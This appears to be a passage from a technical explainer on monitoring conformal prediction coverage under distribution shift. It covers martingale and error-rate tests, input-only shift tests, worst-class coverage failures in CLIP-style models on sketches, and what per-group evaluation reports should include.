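Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, found more serious problems with martingales. A martingale that starts on target data cannot detect a shift that was present from the beginning, because those data are exchangeable with each other. A team that launches a product in Swahili would see no alarm, however poor the English threshold was. Starting with 100 source examples helped in their simulation, but many runs still missed a harmful shift. The martingales also behaved similarly under slow harmless and slow harmful drift, and a martingale's value can fall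 again once the shifted data become the norm.

Podkopaev and Ramdas instead track the error rate. They compute a lower confidence bound on the target error rate that remains valid at every moment, and raise an alarm when this bound exceeds an upper bound on the source error rate plus a stated tolerance. If an error is defined as a prediction set that misses the true answer, the method monitors coverage directly.

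### Testing only the inputs

The kind of classifier that estimates likelihood ratios can also test whether source and target inputs differ. They do if it does better than guessing on inputs it has not seen. This test needs no target labels, but it can suggest a loss of coverage where there is none, or miss a real one. A classifier separates English from Swahili almost perfectly, whether coverage in Swahili is 90% or 60%. In the hate-speech study, it could do no better than guessing, because the posts were the same in every country and only the labels differed.

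*WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) illustrates both problems with a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. If the patient population becomes younger, a test on the inputs can raise an alarm even though younger patients are easier to predict. If a new microbe makes children much sicker, the test raises no alarm because the patients' ages have not changed.

Their method runs two martingales, one on the inputs alone and one on scores reweighted for covariate shift. If only the second raises an alarm, that suggests concept shift. If the inputs change only mildly, the weights adapt, which can prevent an unnecessary alarm. The second martingale needs true answers, so this diagnosis requires labelled data.

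### When the average hides the failures

A check of average coverage can miss groups with almost no coverage. Sharma and Dutta (2026), in *Does Marginal Coverage Guarantee Class-Conditional Safety for Zero-Shot VLMs Under Shift?*, tested CLIP, OpenCLIP and SigLIP, which classify images by matching them to written descriptions. They calibrated prediction sets for 90% coverage on photographs from 1,000 classes, then applied them to sketches of the same classes.

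Average coverage on the sketches was about 86% for all three models, but in the worst classes it was zero. With only 50 sketches per class, some classes would show low coverage by chance, so Sharma and Dutta simulated a predictor with exactly 90% coverage in every class. Coverage fell below 70% in 10–12% of the real classes, compared with almost none in the simulation.

A class's coverage, accuracy and confidence on the photographs were only weakly correlated with its coverage on the sketches (0.06–0.19). Its accuracy on the sketches was more strongly correlated (about 0.7), but measuring that requires labelled sketches. Calibrating a separate threshold for each class on the photographs left the worst classes with zero coverage on the sketches.

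One repair used unlabelled sketches to realign the scores. It raised average coverage to 89–90% but left the worst class at zero, a failure that checking only the average would have missed. Calibrating each class on labelled sketches raised the worst class to about 75%. That is close to a full repair, because even if all 1,000 classes were well covered, the worst would measure about 74% by chance with 50 test images each. With 15 labels per class, or 15,000 in total, the worst class reached only about 53%.

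These groups are classes, which nobody knows until someone labels the image, while a system can often identify a language or region beforehand, but the same check applies to both. When there are many groups, the lowest measured coverage has to be compared with what chance would produce. If 50 languages all had 90% true coverage and 100 test labels each, the lowest measured coverage would typically be about 83%.

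### What to report for each group

For each language or region, an evaluation should report coverage with a confidence interval. If 36 of 40 prediction sets contain the true answer, measured coverage is 90%, but the 95% interval runs from about 77% to 96%, so true coverage could be well below 90%. If 213 of 250 do, measured coverage is 85%, and the interval runs from about 80% to 89%, which is good evidence that coverage falls short of a 90% target.

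Coverage reports should include average set size, since large sets can achieve any target. For CLIP, raising the target to 99.9% produced sets that contained 453 of the 1,000 classes on average, and the worst class still had only 31% coverage.

The admitted share measures how much work the system does by itself, and the error rate among admitted answers measures how safely it does that work. Coverage among admitted cases also needs to be labelled as such. Sharma and Dutta found 88% coverage when they kept only sketches for which CLIP returned at most five classes, which were 47% of all the sketches.

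A study should report the number of labels used for calibration and for testing separately, along with the number of independent items or the effective number of pixels. Small calibration sets can reveal a software problem. *When Is a Conformal Guarantee Fair?* (2026), an audit of models that predict the course of Alzheimer's disease, describes code that uses the largest calibration score when the formula calls for an infinite threshold. With five calibration examples, this error gives average coverage of 5/6, or 83%, even if the data are exchangeable.

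Finally, the evaluation should state whether the calibration and test data were separated at random, by official split, by region or by date. A random split can show 90% coverage when a later sample or a new region would not, as happened with the Moroccan tweets and the held-out American states. The evaluation should also state whether anyone saw the test results before choosing the threshold, because adjusting the threshold until it passes uses the test labels for calibration.
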